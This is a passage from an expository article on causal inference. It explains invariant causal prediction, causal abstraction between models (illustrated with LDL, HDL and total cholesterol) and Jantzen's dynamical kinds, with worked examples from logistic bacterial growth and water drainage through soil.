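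Simulations show the same trade-off. Across 100 kinds of artificial network, invariant prediction kept its rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while every rival's rate reached 40% or more in some of them. But invariant prediction was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100, compared with 54 for a method that assumes non-normal noise.

The yeast experiments also test only whether one gene affects another, directly or through other genes, while the method is meant to find direct causes. A common approach in biology is to draw an arrow from one gene to another whenever deleting the first changes the second, and then erase arrows that a longer path seems to explain. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* proves that neither step is guaranteed to lead to the right direct causes.

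It is also hard to decide what counts as an effect, because there is only one measurement for each deletion. Meinshausen and colleagues point out that an earlier validation on yeast depended heavily on how an effect was defined. They propose a stricter standard that requires the activity of both the deleted gene and the target to lie outside the range of all the other data. They conclude that such methods can help biologists decide which genes to delete next, which is a more modest use than mapping the network.

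### When an action counts as an intervention

Deleting a gene may also disturb other parts of the network, which is one explanation Peters and colleagues offer for their two failures. Outside the laboratory, it is often less clear that an action intervenes on the variable in the model. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) discusses a novelist who has data on many books and wants to know whether romance or science fiction would sell better. An intervention in the causal model sets the variable "genre" to romance, but the novelist can only decide to write a romance, and may not be good at writing one.

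The model would still be useful if sales depended on genre and the author's past sales by the same rule in the old data as in anything the novelist might do. Johnston and colleagues prove that this assumption is equivalent to a symmetry in the data. Given enough data, the novelist could swap other people's books for their own without changing the prediction. Writing hundreds of novels and recording their sales would then be no more informative than looking up the sales of hundreds of novels by strangers. Few novelists would accept this, so the symmetry is usually too strong to assume.

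Johnston and colleagues then show that a weaker assumption, which they call precedent, can sometimes replace it. Precedent means that people have already done everything the novelist might do, in every situation the novelist might face, and that the data include the results. The data need not record which situation each book came from. The proof also requires that the mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another and that certain variables in the data are conditionally independent. Under these conditions, the same rule holds for the novelist's own actions, so the novelist can treat them as interventions.

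Unlike the stronger symmetry, this argument relies partly on the independence in the data, which the novelist can check. But it doesn't cover an action without precedent, such as writing a science fiction novel designed to make the bookseller's algorithm classify it as romance.

### One mechanism or the whole network

Invariant prediction tests the rule for one target at a time. The other variables' distributions, their rules and even the arrows among them may differ between environments, as long as the target's rule stays the same. Two strains of yeast can therefore share the mechanism that controls one gene even if they differ in everything else.

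To show that two strains had the same causal structure throughout, researchers would have to repeat the test with every gene as the target. Each test would need data from environments in which nobody had intervened on that gene, with enough variation to reveal any difference. Even if all the rules matched, they would not determine every counterfactual, because each sample appears in only one environment, just as each patient in Dawid's example showed only one of two outcomes.

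Often, though, a shared mechanism is all someone needs. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, consider a factory that repeats three production steps and wants to replace the third with a new version. It has records of the existing line and separate test results for the new step, but no data on the new line as a whole, because that line doesn't exist yet. If the mechanisms of the first two steps are the same as on the old line, and the mechanism of the new step is the same as in the tests, the factory can combine what it has learned about each to predict the new line's output.

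Rabel and Runge define a mechanism as a rule that gives the probabilities of an outcome for each combination of inputs, together with the places where the rule applies and a symmetry that maps each of these places to every other. On the factory line, the symmetry is a shift in time by any multiple of three steps, which moves one occurrence of the first step, along with its inputs, to another. The factory can treat measurements related by this shift as repetitions of the same mechanism, so one long run can replace many separate samples. For the tests of the new step, the symmetry is that the order of the samples doesn't matter.

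The symmetries also specify which mechanisms stay the same when the factory replaces another one. Rabel and Runge assume these symmetries and do not try to discover them from data. The prediction for the new line will be wrong if, for example, the new step behaves differently in the factory than it did in the tests.

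## Total cholesterol: models of one system with different variables

Researchers once regarded total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. They tested this with diets that changed patients' total cholesterol, but higher totals raised the risk of heart disease in some trials and lowered it in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes this contradiction to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. According to the American Heart Association, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it.

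Suppose a made-up risk score equals 2 × LDL − HDL. A patient with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 200 and a score of 250. A patient with 100 of each also has a total of 200, but a score of 100. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect on risk. A diet that adds 10 to LDL raises the score by 20, and a diet that adds 10 to HDL lowers it by 10, so two careful trials of "raising cholesterol" can reach opposite conclusions.

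We can't use Verma and Pearl's rule to compare a model that contains LDL and HDL with one that contains only total cholesterol. We first need a way to translate between their variables.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues use two translations of the kind introduced with the bank accounts, $\tau$ for states and $\omega$ for interventions. For cholesterol, $\tau$ adds LDL to HDL and leaves the risk score alone:

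$$
\tau(\text{LDL}, \text{HDL}, \text{risk}) = (\text{LDL} + \text{HDL},\ \text{risk})
$$

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention, intervening in the detailed model and translating the result gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

Two further conditions apply to $\omega$. First, every permitted coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that it can be carried out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order. If intervention A fixes every variable that intervention B fixes, at the same values, then A's translation must fix every variable that B's translation fixes, again at the same values. The two translations may be identical, even if A fixes more variables than B.

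An example adapted from Rubenstein and colleagues shows why the order condition is needed. Suppose risk depends only on the total, and each patient's HDL is below 100 by exactly as much as their LDL is above it. The total is then always 200, but if someone fixes HDL at 100, it varies from patient to patient. Suppose also that the total in a coarse model varies in the same way when nobody intervenes. We can make all the distributions match by translating "do nothing" as "set the total to 200" and "fix HDL at 100" as "do nothing". But this translation turns leaving patients alone into treating them, which violates the order condition. Fixing HDL includes everything that doing nothing does, so its translation would have to include setting the total, but it is translated as doing nothing.

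For the original risk score, suppose we can either do nothing or impose any diet that fixes both LDL and HDL. If we translate each diet as setting the total, no coarse model is exact, because "set the total to 200" would have to produce scores of both 250 and 100. But the definition also lets us translate the diet that scores 250 as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 250" and the diet that scores 100 as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100". Both routes then agree for every diet, so the transformation is exact. However, the coarse model no longer predicts anything about the effect of cholesterol, because every diet sets the risk directly.

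### Tightening the definition

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when the two differ in important ways. One reason is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide the differences. Suppose the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and the noise in each model has a fixed value. Each model then produces only one state. A translation that sends every state of the cholesterol model to the one state the gas grill model produces makes the grill model an exact transformation of the cholesterol model, and the same method works in reverse.

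Beckers and Halpern therefore require a match for every noise distribution in the detailed model, and they call the result a uniform transformation. Saulus and colleagues also use this stricter condition. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a less extreme example of the problem, in which a coarse model remains an exact transformation even after it loses one of its causal links. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the criticism doesn't apply to its own version of causal models, which requires consistency under intervention regardless of the probabilities.

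A second loophole is the freedom to choose $\omega$, as in the case of the diets that set the risk. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two variables, X and Y, where Y copies the value of X in the first model and doesn't depend on X in the second. Suppose the only interventions we allow are setting X in the first model, and setting both X and Y to the same value in the second. X and Y are then equal under every permitted intervention, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow from X to Y.

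To close this loophole, Beckers and Halpern derive the translation of interventions, $\omega_\tau$, from the translation of states. For example, a diet that sets LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 corresponds to the set of all states with those two values and any value of the risk, including values that the risk equation would never produce. Applying $\tau$ to this set gives every coarse state in which the total is 200, so the diet translates as "set the total to 200", and we can no longer say that it sets the risk. If the translated set doesn't correspond to fixing some coarse variables and leaving the others free, the intervention has no translation.

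The third loophole allows the supposedly coarse model to contain more detail than the other one. Someone could add a switch to the coarse model and let the risk behave in any way when the switch is off. If $\tau$ maps every detailed state to a coarse state with the switch on, no comparison will test what happens when it is off. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring every coarse state to be the translation of some detailed state.

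These changes lead to their definition of a τ-abstraction. The permitted coarse interventions must be exactly the translations of the permitted detailed ones. There must also be a translation $\tau_U$ of the noise, covering every possible value of the coarse model's noise, such that

$$
\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)
$$

for every noise value $u$ and permitted intervention $i$. Here $M_L(u,i)$ is the state that the detailed model reaches with noise $u$ under intervention $i$, and $M_H$ does the same for the coarse model. The equation compares individual cases, so differences can't cancel out in a distribution. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) starts from this definition because it considers exact transformations "arguably too flexible".

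### Strong and constructive abstraction

Whether a coarse model is a τ-abstraction still depends on which interventions we permit. Suppose we permit only diets that set LDL and HDL to equal levels. The risk score then always equals half the total, and a coarse model that uses this rule is a τ-abstraction. But the model would predict the wrong risk score for other diets.

Strong abstraction removes this choice by requiring us to permit every detailed intervention that has a translation. It also requires the translations together to include every possible intervention on the coarse model. The comparison must then again include the diet with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50, and the coarse model fails.

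A model can be useful without being a strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with mass $m$, velocity $v$ and height $h$, and a coarse model that contains only its kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and its potential energy, $9.81mh$. If we fix only the mass, both energies can still take any value, since velocity and height can vary. By the rule for $\omega_\tau$, fixing the mass therefore translates as doing nothing. But doubling the mass of an object at a given height and velocity doubles both energies, so the energy model isn't a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions we allow are doing nothing and setting mass, velocity and height together.

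Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction with the added condition that each coarse variable must come from its own separate group of detailed variables. The coarse model can ignore any detailed variables that are left over. The energy model would fail this condition too, because mass contributes to both energies. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. Their example is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements, where the coarse model replaces the voters with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Setting every vote in a group can be translated into the coarse model, but setting a single vote to yes cannot, because it restricts the group's count to between 1 and 33 without fixing it.

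Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if its conditions exclude them.

### When the total is good enough

If the risk score is instead 2 × LDL + 2 × HDL, both patients with a total of 200 have a score of 400, and the coarse rule "risk = 2 × total" is correct for any mixture. If LDL and HDL can each range from 0 to 300, this coarse model is a constructive abstraction. Any diet that fixes both levels translates as setting the total to their sum. Fixing LDL alone at 150 has no translation, because it restricts the total to between 150 and 450 without setting it to a single value.

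Without limits on their range, LDL and HDL could be any number, positive or negative, and fixing LDL would leave the total free to take any value. Fixing LDL would then translate as doing nothing, like fixing the mass in the energy example, and the abstraction would no longer be strong. Beckers and Halpern seem to overlook this when they classify as constructive an example from Rubenstein and colleagues that averages variables without limits.

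In that example, several causes have linear effects on several outcomes, and the coarse model contains only the average cause and the average outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the transformation is exact if every cause has the same total effect, summed over the outcomes, and the permitted interventions set all the causes together, all the outcomes together, or both. With a single outcome, the weights must be equal, but with two outcomes they can differ. Suppose LDL adds 2 points per unit to one score and 1 to another, while HDL subtracts 1 from the first and adds 4 to the second. Total cholesterol doesn't determine either score, but the sum of the two scores is always three times total cholesterol.

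Real weights for LDL and HDL are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the size of a coarse model's errors also matters. With the original score and a total of 200, the risk can be anything from −200 to 400, and the best single prediction, 100, can be wrong by 300. If the score were 1.1 × LDL + 0.9 × HDL, a prediction of 200 would never be wrong by more than 20. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a small, slightly inaccurate model may sometimes be preferable to an exact but complicated one. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) studies how such errors combine when someone simplifies a model in several steps. It also proposes treating a high error as a sign that the measured variables are poorly suited to causal description, as total cholesterol was with the original score.

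### Models that share some of their variables

Abstraction works in only one direction, whereas equivalence has to work in both. Even when the coarse model is perfect, we can calculate the total from LDL and HDL but can't recover LDL and HDL from the total. *Equivalent Causal Models*, a separate proposal by Beckers, defines a two-way equivalence for models that share some variables, without translating those variables. Two such models are equivalent if they imply the same causal relations among the shared variables, whatever other variables either model contains.

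Beckers divides this into two requirements. One is structural equivalence, which means that the same changes in some shared variables can lead, step by step, to the same changes in others. A step may involve several variables at once. For example, one model might have the single equation $E = 2C$, and another $A = C$, $B = C$ and $E = A + B$. In the second, changing $C$ from 0 to 1 raises $E$ from 0 to 2, but only through $A$ and $B$ together. Beckers counts the two models as equivalent with regard to $C$ and $E$.

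Functional equivalence means that the same values are sufficient for the same outcomes. A set of values is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the other variables do, either directly or through a chain of such guarantees. One of Beckers's examples shows why this adds something. All its variables are 0 or 1, and both models contain $C = D$, $A = \text{not } D$ and $F = \text{not } C$. They differ in how they determine $E$:

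$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Model 1:}\quad & E = A \text{ or } C \text{ or } F\\
\text{Model 2:}\quad & E = B \text{ or } C \text{ or } F, \qquad B = A \text{ and not } C
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first model, $A = 1$ guarantees $E = 1$, while in the second, $A$ acts only through $B$, and $C = 1$ blocks that route. Interventions on the shared variables can't reveal this difference, because whenever $C$ blocks $A$, it also makes $E = 1$ by itself. The models are structurally equivalent. They also meet Halpern's earlier criterion, which requires only that interventions on the shared variables have the same results in both models. Beckers still counts them as different, because when $A$ and $C$ are both 1, they contribute equally to $E$ in the first model but not in the second.

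Functional equivalence isn't enough either. Suppose one model has $Y = D$ and $X = D$, and another has $X = D$, $V = D$ and $Y = (V \text{ and } X) \text{ or } D$. The two are functionally equivalent, but $X$ can affect $Y$ only in the second, and only if someone holds $V$ at 1 while $D$ is 0. Beckers therefore requires both kinds of equivalence. Someone who only wants to predict the effects of interventions on the shared variables can use Halpern's weaker criterion. Beckers's distinctions matter more for working out which event caused a particular outcome, and Beckers plans to apply them to that problem.

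This approach doesn't settle the cholesterol case. We can't give the models a shared variable by adding total cholesterol to the detailed model, next to LDL and HDL. The total is their sum, so nobody can change it while holding both of them fixed, but a causal model with all three variables would allow that intervention. Relating the models requires a translation between their variables, and Beckers leaves extending these equivalences to general translations for future work.

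### Category theory

Several authors have tried to bring these definitions together using category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. In *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo treat a causal graph as a wiring diagram. A causal model fills in the diagram by giving each variable a set of possible values and each mechanism a table of probabilities. To compare two models whose graphs correspond in a suitable way, they look for a translation of each variable that commutes with the mechanisms. For cholesterol, the diagram is

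$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
(\text{LDL}, \text{HDL}) & \xrightarrow{\ \text{detailed mechanism}\ } & \text{risk}\\
{\scriptstyle \text{add}}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle \text{leave alone}}\\
\text{total} & \xrightarrow{\ \text{coarse mechanism}\ } & \text{risk}
\end{array}
$$

Both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same risk if the weights are equal, but no coarse mechanism can make them agree with the original weights. Mathematicians call a family of translations a natural transformation if the two routes always agree. Otsuka and Saigo call this relation between models an abstraction, and an equivalence if every translation is reversible, which makes the difference between one-way and two-way comparisons precise. They also show that predictions about interventions carry over consistently from one model to the other.

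In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) consider this version better suited to relating equivalent models than to simplifying a model. They apply natural transformations to the questions that people can use a model to answer, such as how risk changes when someone sets total cholesterol. The special cases of this approach include exact transformations, constructive abstraction, a version for counterfactuals, and the methods researchers use to compare neural networks with algorithms.

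The special cases differ in which questions they match and in which direction. An exact transformation maps concrete interventions on the detailed model, such as setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, to counterparts on the coarse model. Lorenz and Tull show that constructive abstraction can instead start from the coarse model. Setting the total, with the value left open, corresponds to setting LDL and HDL, so one equation covers every value. They regard this as the more fundamental way to describe constructive abstraction.

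Their approach also leads to a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each coarse mechanism must correspond to a part of the detailed model's diagram. The election example meets this condition. Now suppose a diet determines the activity of the liver, which in turn determines both LDL and HDL. A coarse model could leave out the liver and draw separate arrows from the diet to LDL and to HDL. If no chance is involved, the coarse model gives the correct result under every intervention on the remaining variables, so it is a constructive abstraction. But both of its mechanisms rely on the same liver. Whether it meets the stricter condition depends on the rules for redrawing diagrams. It fails if the rules allow mechanisms that involve chance, because two separate livers could respond differently to the same diet. It passes if the rules assume that every mechanism is deterministic, because two copies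 of the liver would always do the same thing.

Lorenz and Tull prove that, under the rules that allow for chance, this stricter relation can be checked from the mechanisms and the wiring alone, without mentioning interventions. They don't yet know whether all the useful examples of constructive abstraction satisfy it. They also write that researchers don't agree on which definition of abstraction suits which situation.

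## Bacterial growth: comparing systems by the changes that commute with time

Abstraction compares causal models that someone has already written down, but researchers often don't agree on a model for bacteria. Sun, Kičiatovas and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering data-driven microbial growth models with symbolic regression*, point out that many competing models, based on different theories, can fit measurements of microbial growth. Jantzen (2013), in *Dynamical kinds and ecological theory*, blames the usual test of such models, which checks whether their solutions fit a measured growth curve. Several models that posit very different causes can pass this test. Jantzen instead proposes comparing how systems respond to certain changes.

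### Which classes support generalisation

The proposal answers a broader question about how science generalises. Chemists, for example, want laws that cover a whole type of reaction, not just a model of one beaker, so they need to know which reactions belong together. Philosophers call a class projectible if we can extend what we learn about some of its members to the rest.

Jantzen (2021), in *Scientific Variables*, gives an example of a class that is not projectible. On a typical evening the air in a town cools, while the engines of running cars warm up. Someone who looked only at those cars would find that the air gets colder as the engines get hotter. But starting another engine won't cool the air, and the pattern disappears in a larger sample that includes cars with their engines off.

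Many philosophers explain projectible classes as natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), these are groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, describe two main traditions. Essentialists define a kind by a few properties that all its members and nothing else have, but species, diseases and even chemical substances seem to lack such properties. Other philosophers define a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, which leaves its boundaries vague.

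Jantzen defines kinds by how systems respond to interventions as time passes. Serpico and Guala's definition also involves time, but it groups systems that follow similar trajectories, such as states that expand into empires. Jantzen's definition can group a fast-growing species with a slow-growing one, even though their growth curves look quite different. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, equates a kind's naturalness with its degree of projectibility alone. On that view, Jantzen's classes are natural only to the extent that they support generalisations.

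### Symmetries, structures and kinds

Doubling the bank balance that earned only interest is a dynamical symmetry, because it commutes with time. In general, let $\phi(x, t)$ be the state that a system reaches from state $x$ after time $t$. An intervention $\sigma$ is a dynamical symmetry if

$$
\phi(\sigma(x), t) = \sigma(\phi(x, t))
$$

for every state $x$ and every length of time $t$. Jantzen also gives a more general definition, in which a change to some other variable takes the place of the passing of time.

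A colony of bacteria in a rich medium grows exponentially, so that $dx/dt = rx$ and a population of $x$ becomes $xe^{rt}$ after time $t$. Multiplying the population by $k$ gives $kxe^{rt}$ whether we do it before or after the colony grows, so every such scaling is a dynamical symmetry. These are the only symmetries for a living colony. If a symmetry takes 10 bacteria to 20, it must also double every population that 10 bacteria grow into, because 20 bacteria always grow into twice as many in the same time. Like the interest rate, the growth rate $r$ makes no difference, even if it is negative, so a colony that shrinks by 10% an hour has the same symmetries as one that grows by 10%.

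Applying one dynamical symmetry after another gives a dynamical symmetry. The symmetry structure is the rule for how they combine. In exponential growth, for example, doubling the population twice is the same as quadrupling it. Jantzen calls the structure non-trivial if it includes the change that does nothing and if, for at least one variable, some changes are not symmetries. A dynamical kind is a class of systems that share a set of dynamical symmetries with a non-trivial structure.

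Mathematicians usually require symmetries to be reversible, as in *Dynamical Systems on Graph Limits and Their Symmetries*, and the symmetries then form a group. Jantzen doesn't require this. Killing every bacterium in a dish commutes with growth, because an empty dish stays empty, but no dynamical symmetry turns an empty dish back into a colony. Combining several symmetries can also take a system outside the range in which its law holds, for example by overstretching a spring.

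### What the symmetries reveal about causes

Jantzen proves that a system has a non-trivial symmetry structure exactly when at least one of its variables directly causes another. Suppose turning a heater from low to high warms a room from 18 °C to 22 °C. Turning up the heater stands in for the passage of time, and the intervention is setting the room to 18 °C, whatever its temperature was before. The room ends at 22 °C if we set the temperature before turning up the heater, but at 18 °C if we set it afterwards. The two operations don't commute, so the structure is non-trivial. The same argument works for any cause and effect, because we can reset the effect to its old value before or after changing the cause.

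If the heater had no effect on the room, turning it up would not change the temperature, and every change to the temperature would commute with turning up the heater. A change that doesn't commute therefore shows that there is a causal relation. If we replace the heater with time, a population of bacteria counts as a cause of itself, because its size now determines its size a moment later.

The theorem shows only that some causal relation exists. Jantzen writes that nobody knows exactly how much causal structure a set of dynamical symmetries determines, though the symmetries seem to determine which variables directly affect which others and the broad form of each effect. Jantzen also concedes in *Kinds of process and the levels of selection* that the theory has a practical weakness, because it is usually hard to work out all of a system's symmetries from its equations.

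### The symmetries of logistic growth

Exponential growth can't continue once nutrients run short. The logistic equation adds a limit $K$, which ecologists call the carrying capacity:

$$
\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)
$$

A small population grows almost exponentially at rate $r$, then levels off as it approaches $K$. To find the symmetries, it helps to divide the population by the room it has left to grow, which gives $u = x/(K - x)$. Then

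$$
\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{K}{(K-x)^2}\,\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,\frac{x}{K-x} = ru
$$

So $u$ grows exponentially, and its symmetries are scalings. Multiplying $u$ by $e^p$ and solving for the new population $\sigma_p(x)$ gives

$$
\frac{\sigma_p(x)}{K - \sigma_p(x)} = e^p\,\frac{x}{K-x}
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
\sigma_p(x) = \frac{Kx}{(1 - e^{-p})x + e^{-p}K}
$$

with one symmetry for each value of $p$. For example, let $K = 100$, $x = 20$ and $p = \ln 2$, so that the symmetry doubles $u$. The population starts with $u = 20/80 = 0.25$. Doubling this to 0.5 takes the population to 33.3. If the colony grows fast enough to triple $u$ every hour, the diagram is

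$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
20 & \xrightarrow{\ \sigma_p\ } & 33.3\\
{\scriptstyle \text{one hour}}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle \text{one hour}}\\
42.9 & \xrightarrow{\ \sigma_p\ } & 60
\end{array}
$$

Doubling the population itself doesn't commute with time. If we double a colony of 20 and then wait an hour, we get 66.7, but if we wait an hour and then double it, we get 85.7.

The growth rate $r$ doesn't appear in the formula for $\sigma_p$. A faster species multiplies $u$ by a larger number each hour, but the order of two multiplications doesn't affect the result. Species with the same $K$ therefore belong to the same dynamical kind, even if their growth rates differ. Changing $K$ changes the symmetries. With $K = 90$, the symmetry for $p = \ln 2$ takes 20 to 32.7 instead of 33.3.

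The symmetry $\sigma_p$ moves a colony to the size it would reach after growing for a time $p/r$, or to an earlier size if $p$ is negative. For a single population between zero and its limit, two growth laws have the same symmetries exactly when their growth rates differ by the same constant factor at every size.

### Are these laws of the same form?

By Jantzen's definition, logistic growth with $K = 100$ and logistic growth with $K = 90$ are different kinds, although most people would say that all logistic equations have the same form, whatever the value of $K$. One species could belong to two kinds if it grew in two dishes with different amounts of food.

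The result can also depend on what we measure. Suppose a large dish supports 100 million bacteria and a smaller one 90 million, at the same density. The two colonies differ in kind if we count bacteria but not if we measure density. Measuring each population as a percentage of its own limit would always remove the difference, just as measuring the bank balance from −100 made the account with deposits look like one without them. Jantzen's definition compares changes to the variables as measured, so it doesn't allow a separate relabelling for each system, although conjugacy, the criterion for logistic maps, does.

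We can't solve the problem by comparing only how the symmetries combine. For any $K$, applying $\sigma_p$ and then $\sigma_q$ is the same as applying $\sigma_{p+q}$. Scalings by $e^p$ and $e^q$ combine in the same way, so this comparison would put logistic growth in the same kind as exponential growth. In these examples, the symmetries themselves distinguish the kinds.

A looser standard is to look for a single equation whose constants can differ between species. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, searched for one using growth curves from six species of bacteria, including *E. coli*, in a range of media. Their program found

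$$
\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left[1 + a\,\big(bx\,e^{cx}\big)^{x^3}\right]
$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, and $r$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for each combination of species and medium. The equation described the curves better than the logistic equation and another classic growth model, although its errors on the test data were not significantly smaller than those of the logistic equation.

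On this looser standard, all six species follow a law of the same form. They would belong to the same dynamical kind only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ also matched, because $r$ is the only constant that affects only the speed of growth. The broader class suits a search for a general growth law, but an equation with four adjustable constants can fit many different curves, so sharing it is weak evidence that two species have the same causes of growth. Within Jantzen's narrower class, if we know how adding bacteria to one colony changes its later size, we can work out the effect of the same addition on another colony, once both have reached the same size.

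### Comparing species without an equation

To apply the theory to real bacteria, researchers need to measure symmetries without knowing the growth law. Jantzen uses the fact that, in a deterministic system, the current state fixes every later state. A symmetry that takes one starting population to another must therefore take each later population in the first culture to the population in the second culture at the same time. Researchers can measure the symmetry by growing a species from two different starting populations, measuring both cultures at the same times and pairing the measurements.

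The table shows these pairs for logistic growth from starting populations of 1 and 25.

| First culture | Second culture, K = 100 | Second culture, K = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.9 | 50 | 48.3 |
| 8.3 | 75 | 70.0 |
| 21.4 | 90 | 82.3 |
| 45.0 | 96.4 | 87.4 |

With $K = 100$, a species that triples $u$ every hour takes four hours to go through these five rows. A species that multiplies $u$ by nine every hour takes two hours, but its pairs lie on the same curve. If a species grew exponentially, its pairs would lie on a straight line, because the second culture would always be 25 times as large as the first.

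The researchers then repeat the experiment with the other species, using the same two starting populations, and compare the curves. More starting populations would give more symmetries to compare. If the system has several variables, the algorithm treats each variable in the second run as a function of all the variables in the first.

Real measurements contain errors, so even two species of the same kind won't give identical curves. Jantzen's algorithm fits the pairs twice, once with a separate polynomial for each species and once with a single polynomial for both. If the species share the symmetry, the single polynomial should predict new data about as well as the separate ones. To estimate how well each fit predicts, the algorithm divides the data into ten parts, fits the polynomials to nine of them and measures the error on the tenth, repeating this until it has tested each part once.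 It chooses the degree of each polynomial in a similar way, raising it until an increase reduces the error by no more than 0.01%.

The two errors will differ slightly by chance, so the algorithm also needs to know how large a difference to ignore. It splits the data from one species in half, treats the halves as if they came from different species, and records the difference between the joint and separate errors. It does the same for the other species and takes the larger difference as its threshold, $\delta$. It reports that the species differ in kind if

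$$
\text{MSE}_{\text{joint}} > \text{MSE}_{\text{separate}} + \delta
$$

where MSE is the average squared error.

### Tests on simulated populations

Jantzen tested the algorithm on simulated populations, whose equations determine which pairs belong to the same kind. In some trials, one population followed the logistic equation and the other followed $dx/dt = rx(1 - (x/K)^\beta)$ with $\beta$ different from 1, so the two belonged to different kinds. The algorithm was more likely to miss the difference when $\beta$ was close to 1 and the growth curves were nearly the same. In other trials, both populations followed the logistic equation but had different growth rates. The algorithm seldom mistook these for different kinds, even when their curves looked very different.

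Another test used logistic populations with limits of 100 and 90, at ten levels of measurement noise. Accuracy stayed above 80% until the noise's standard deviation passed about 12% of the population's range. Half of the comparisons were between populations of the same kind, so guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

Jantzen reports that in 100 trials, the algorithm found a difference between populations of the same kind 8 times. Only half of the trials compared populations of the same kind, so the false positive rate was 16%. The threshold $\delta$ comes from just two chance differences, and it doesn't fix this rate in advance as $\alpha$ does in invariant prediction. Most of the algorithm's errors were missed differences. Its accuracy didn't fall when Jantzen made the noise asymmetric, and it barely depended on the 0.01% setting.

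Jantzen also simulated pairs of species that compete for the same resources:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx_1}{dt} &= r_1x_1\left(1 - \frac{x_1 + \alpha_{12}x_2}{K_1}\right)\\
\frac{dx_2}{dt} &= r_2x_2\left(1 - \frac{x_2 + \alpha_{21}x_1}{K_2}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $\alpha_{12}$ and $\alpha_{21}$ determine how strongly each species holds back the other. Multiplying both growth rates by the same number only changes how fast everything happens, so the system stays in the same kind, but changing their ratio changes the kind. When Jantzen compared a system with growth rates of 2 and 4 to one in which both were 3, the algorithm did at least as well overall as it had with single populations. Oddly, it did no better with very little noise than with a lot.

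This happens because data from the two systems overlap much more for single populations than for competing species. Two single populations that both grow from 1 towards their limits pass through mostly the same values, and if their symmetries differ, the joint polynomial cannot match both at those values. With two competing species, each run traces a curve in a plane with one population on each axis. Curves from systems with different constants barely overlap, so the joint polynomial can fit well even when the symmetries differ, by matching each system's symmetry along its own curve.

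Moderate noise spreads the points around each line until they overlap, and the joint polynomial can no longer fit both systems. Jantzen therefore suggests adding artificial noise to very precise data and checking whether the result changes from "same" to "different".

### Why the test can't establish sameness

A single real difference in symmetries is enough to distinguish two systems, but an experiment can measure only a few of the infinitely many symmetries they would have to share. Suppose a colony's growth rate rises and falls in a cycle that repeats each time the population doubles. Doubling this population commutes with time, because 20 bacteria are at the same point in the cycle as 10, but multiplying it by 1.5 does not. An experiment with starting populations of 10 and 20 would therefore give the same straight line as exponential growth, while one with 10 and 15 could reveal the difference.

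A result of "different" can also mislead if the test's assumptions are wrong. The test assumes that the measured variables determine what happens next, but bacteria often take time to start growing in a new medium. Two cultures of the same size can then grow differently because one has had longer to adjust, and the paired measurements would partly reflect this.

The algorithm also assumes that any randomness comes from the measurements and not from growth itself. Jantzen extends the definition of a dynamical symmetry to random processes by requiring the same probability distribution whether the change is made before or after time passes. A logistic model with added randomness then has the same symmetries $\sigma_p$ as before, but the 2016 algorithm can't measure them because each culture follows its own random path. *A General Metric for the Similarity of Both Stochastic and Deterministic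 System Dynamics* (Shea-Blymyer, Roy and Jantzen, 2021) replaced the yes-or-no result with a graded distance that also covers random systems.

### Water in sand and topsoil

Jantzen applied the theory to a physical system by pouring 1.2 litres of water into a vertical tube with sand or topsoil at the bottom and recording how much had drained through. Half of the water took about 267 seconds to pass through wet sand but only 90 seconds through wet topsoil. Jantzen estimated a symmetry from each run by cutting it in two and treating the later part as a second experiment with a different starting state. This works if the law of drainage doesn't change during the run.

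The symmetries for sand and topsoil were not significantly different, so Jantzen put them in the same kind and introduced a new variable, "intrinsic resistance", to account for the difference in speed. The test can't establish that two systems are the same, so the data alone don't justify this step. But the new variable did support a generalisation. When Jantzen changed the water pressure, the sand's resistance varied exponentially with the pressure.

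Jantzen also argues that sand and topsoil must differ in kind when they dry out, because sand's resistance rises as it dries while topsoil's falls. But a difference in direction does not show this, since growing and shrinking colonies can have exactly the same symmetries. To settle the question, Jantzen would need to measure the symmetries of drying itself.

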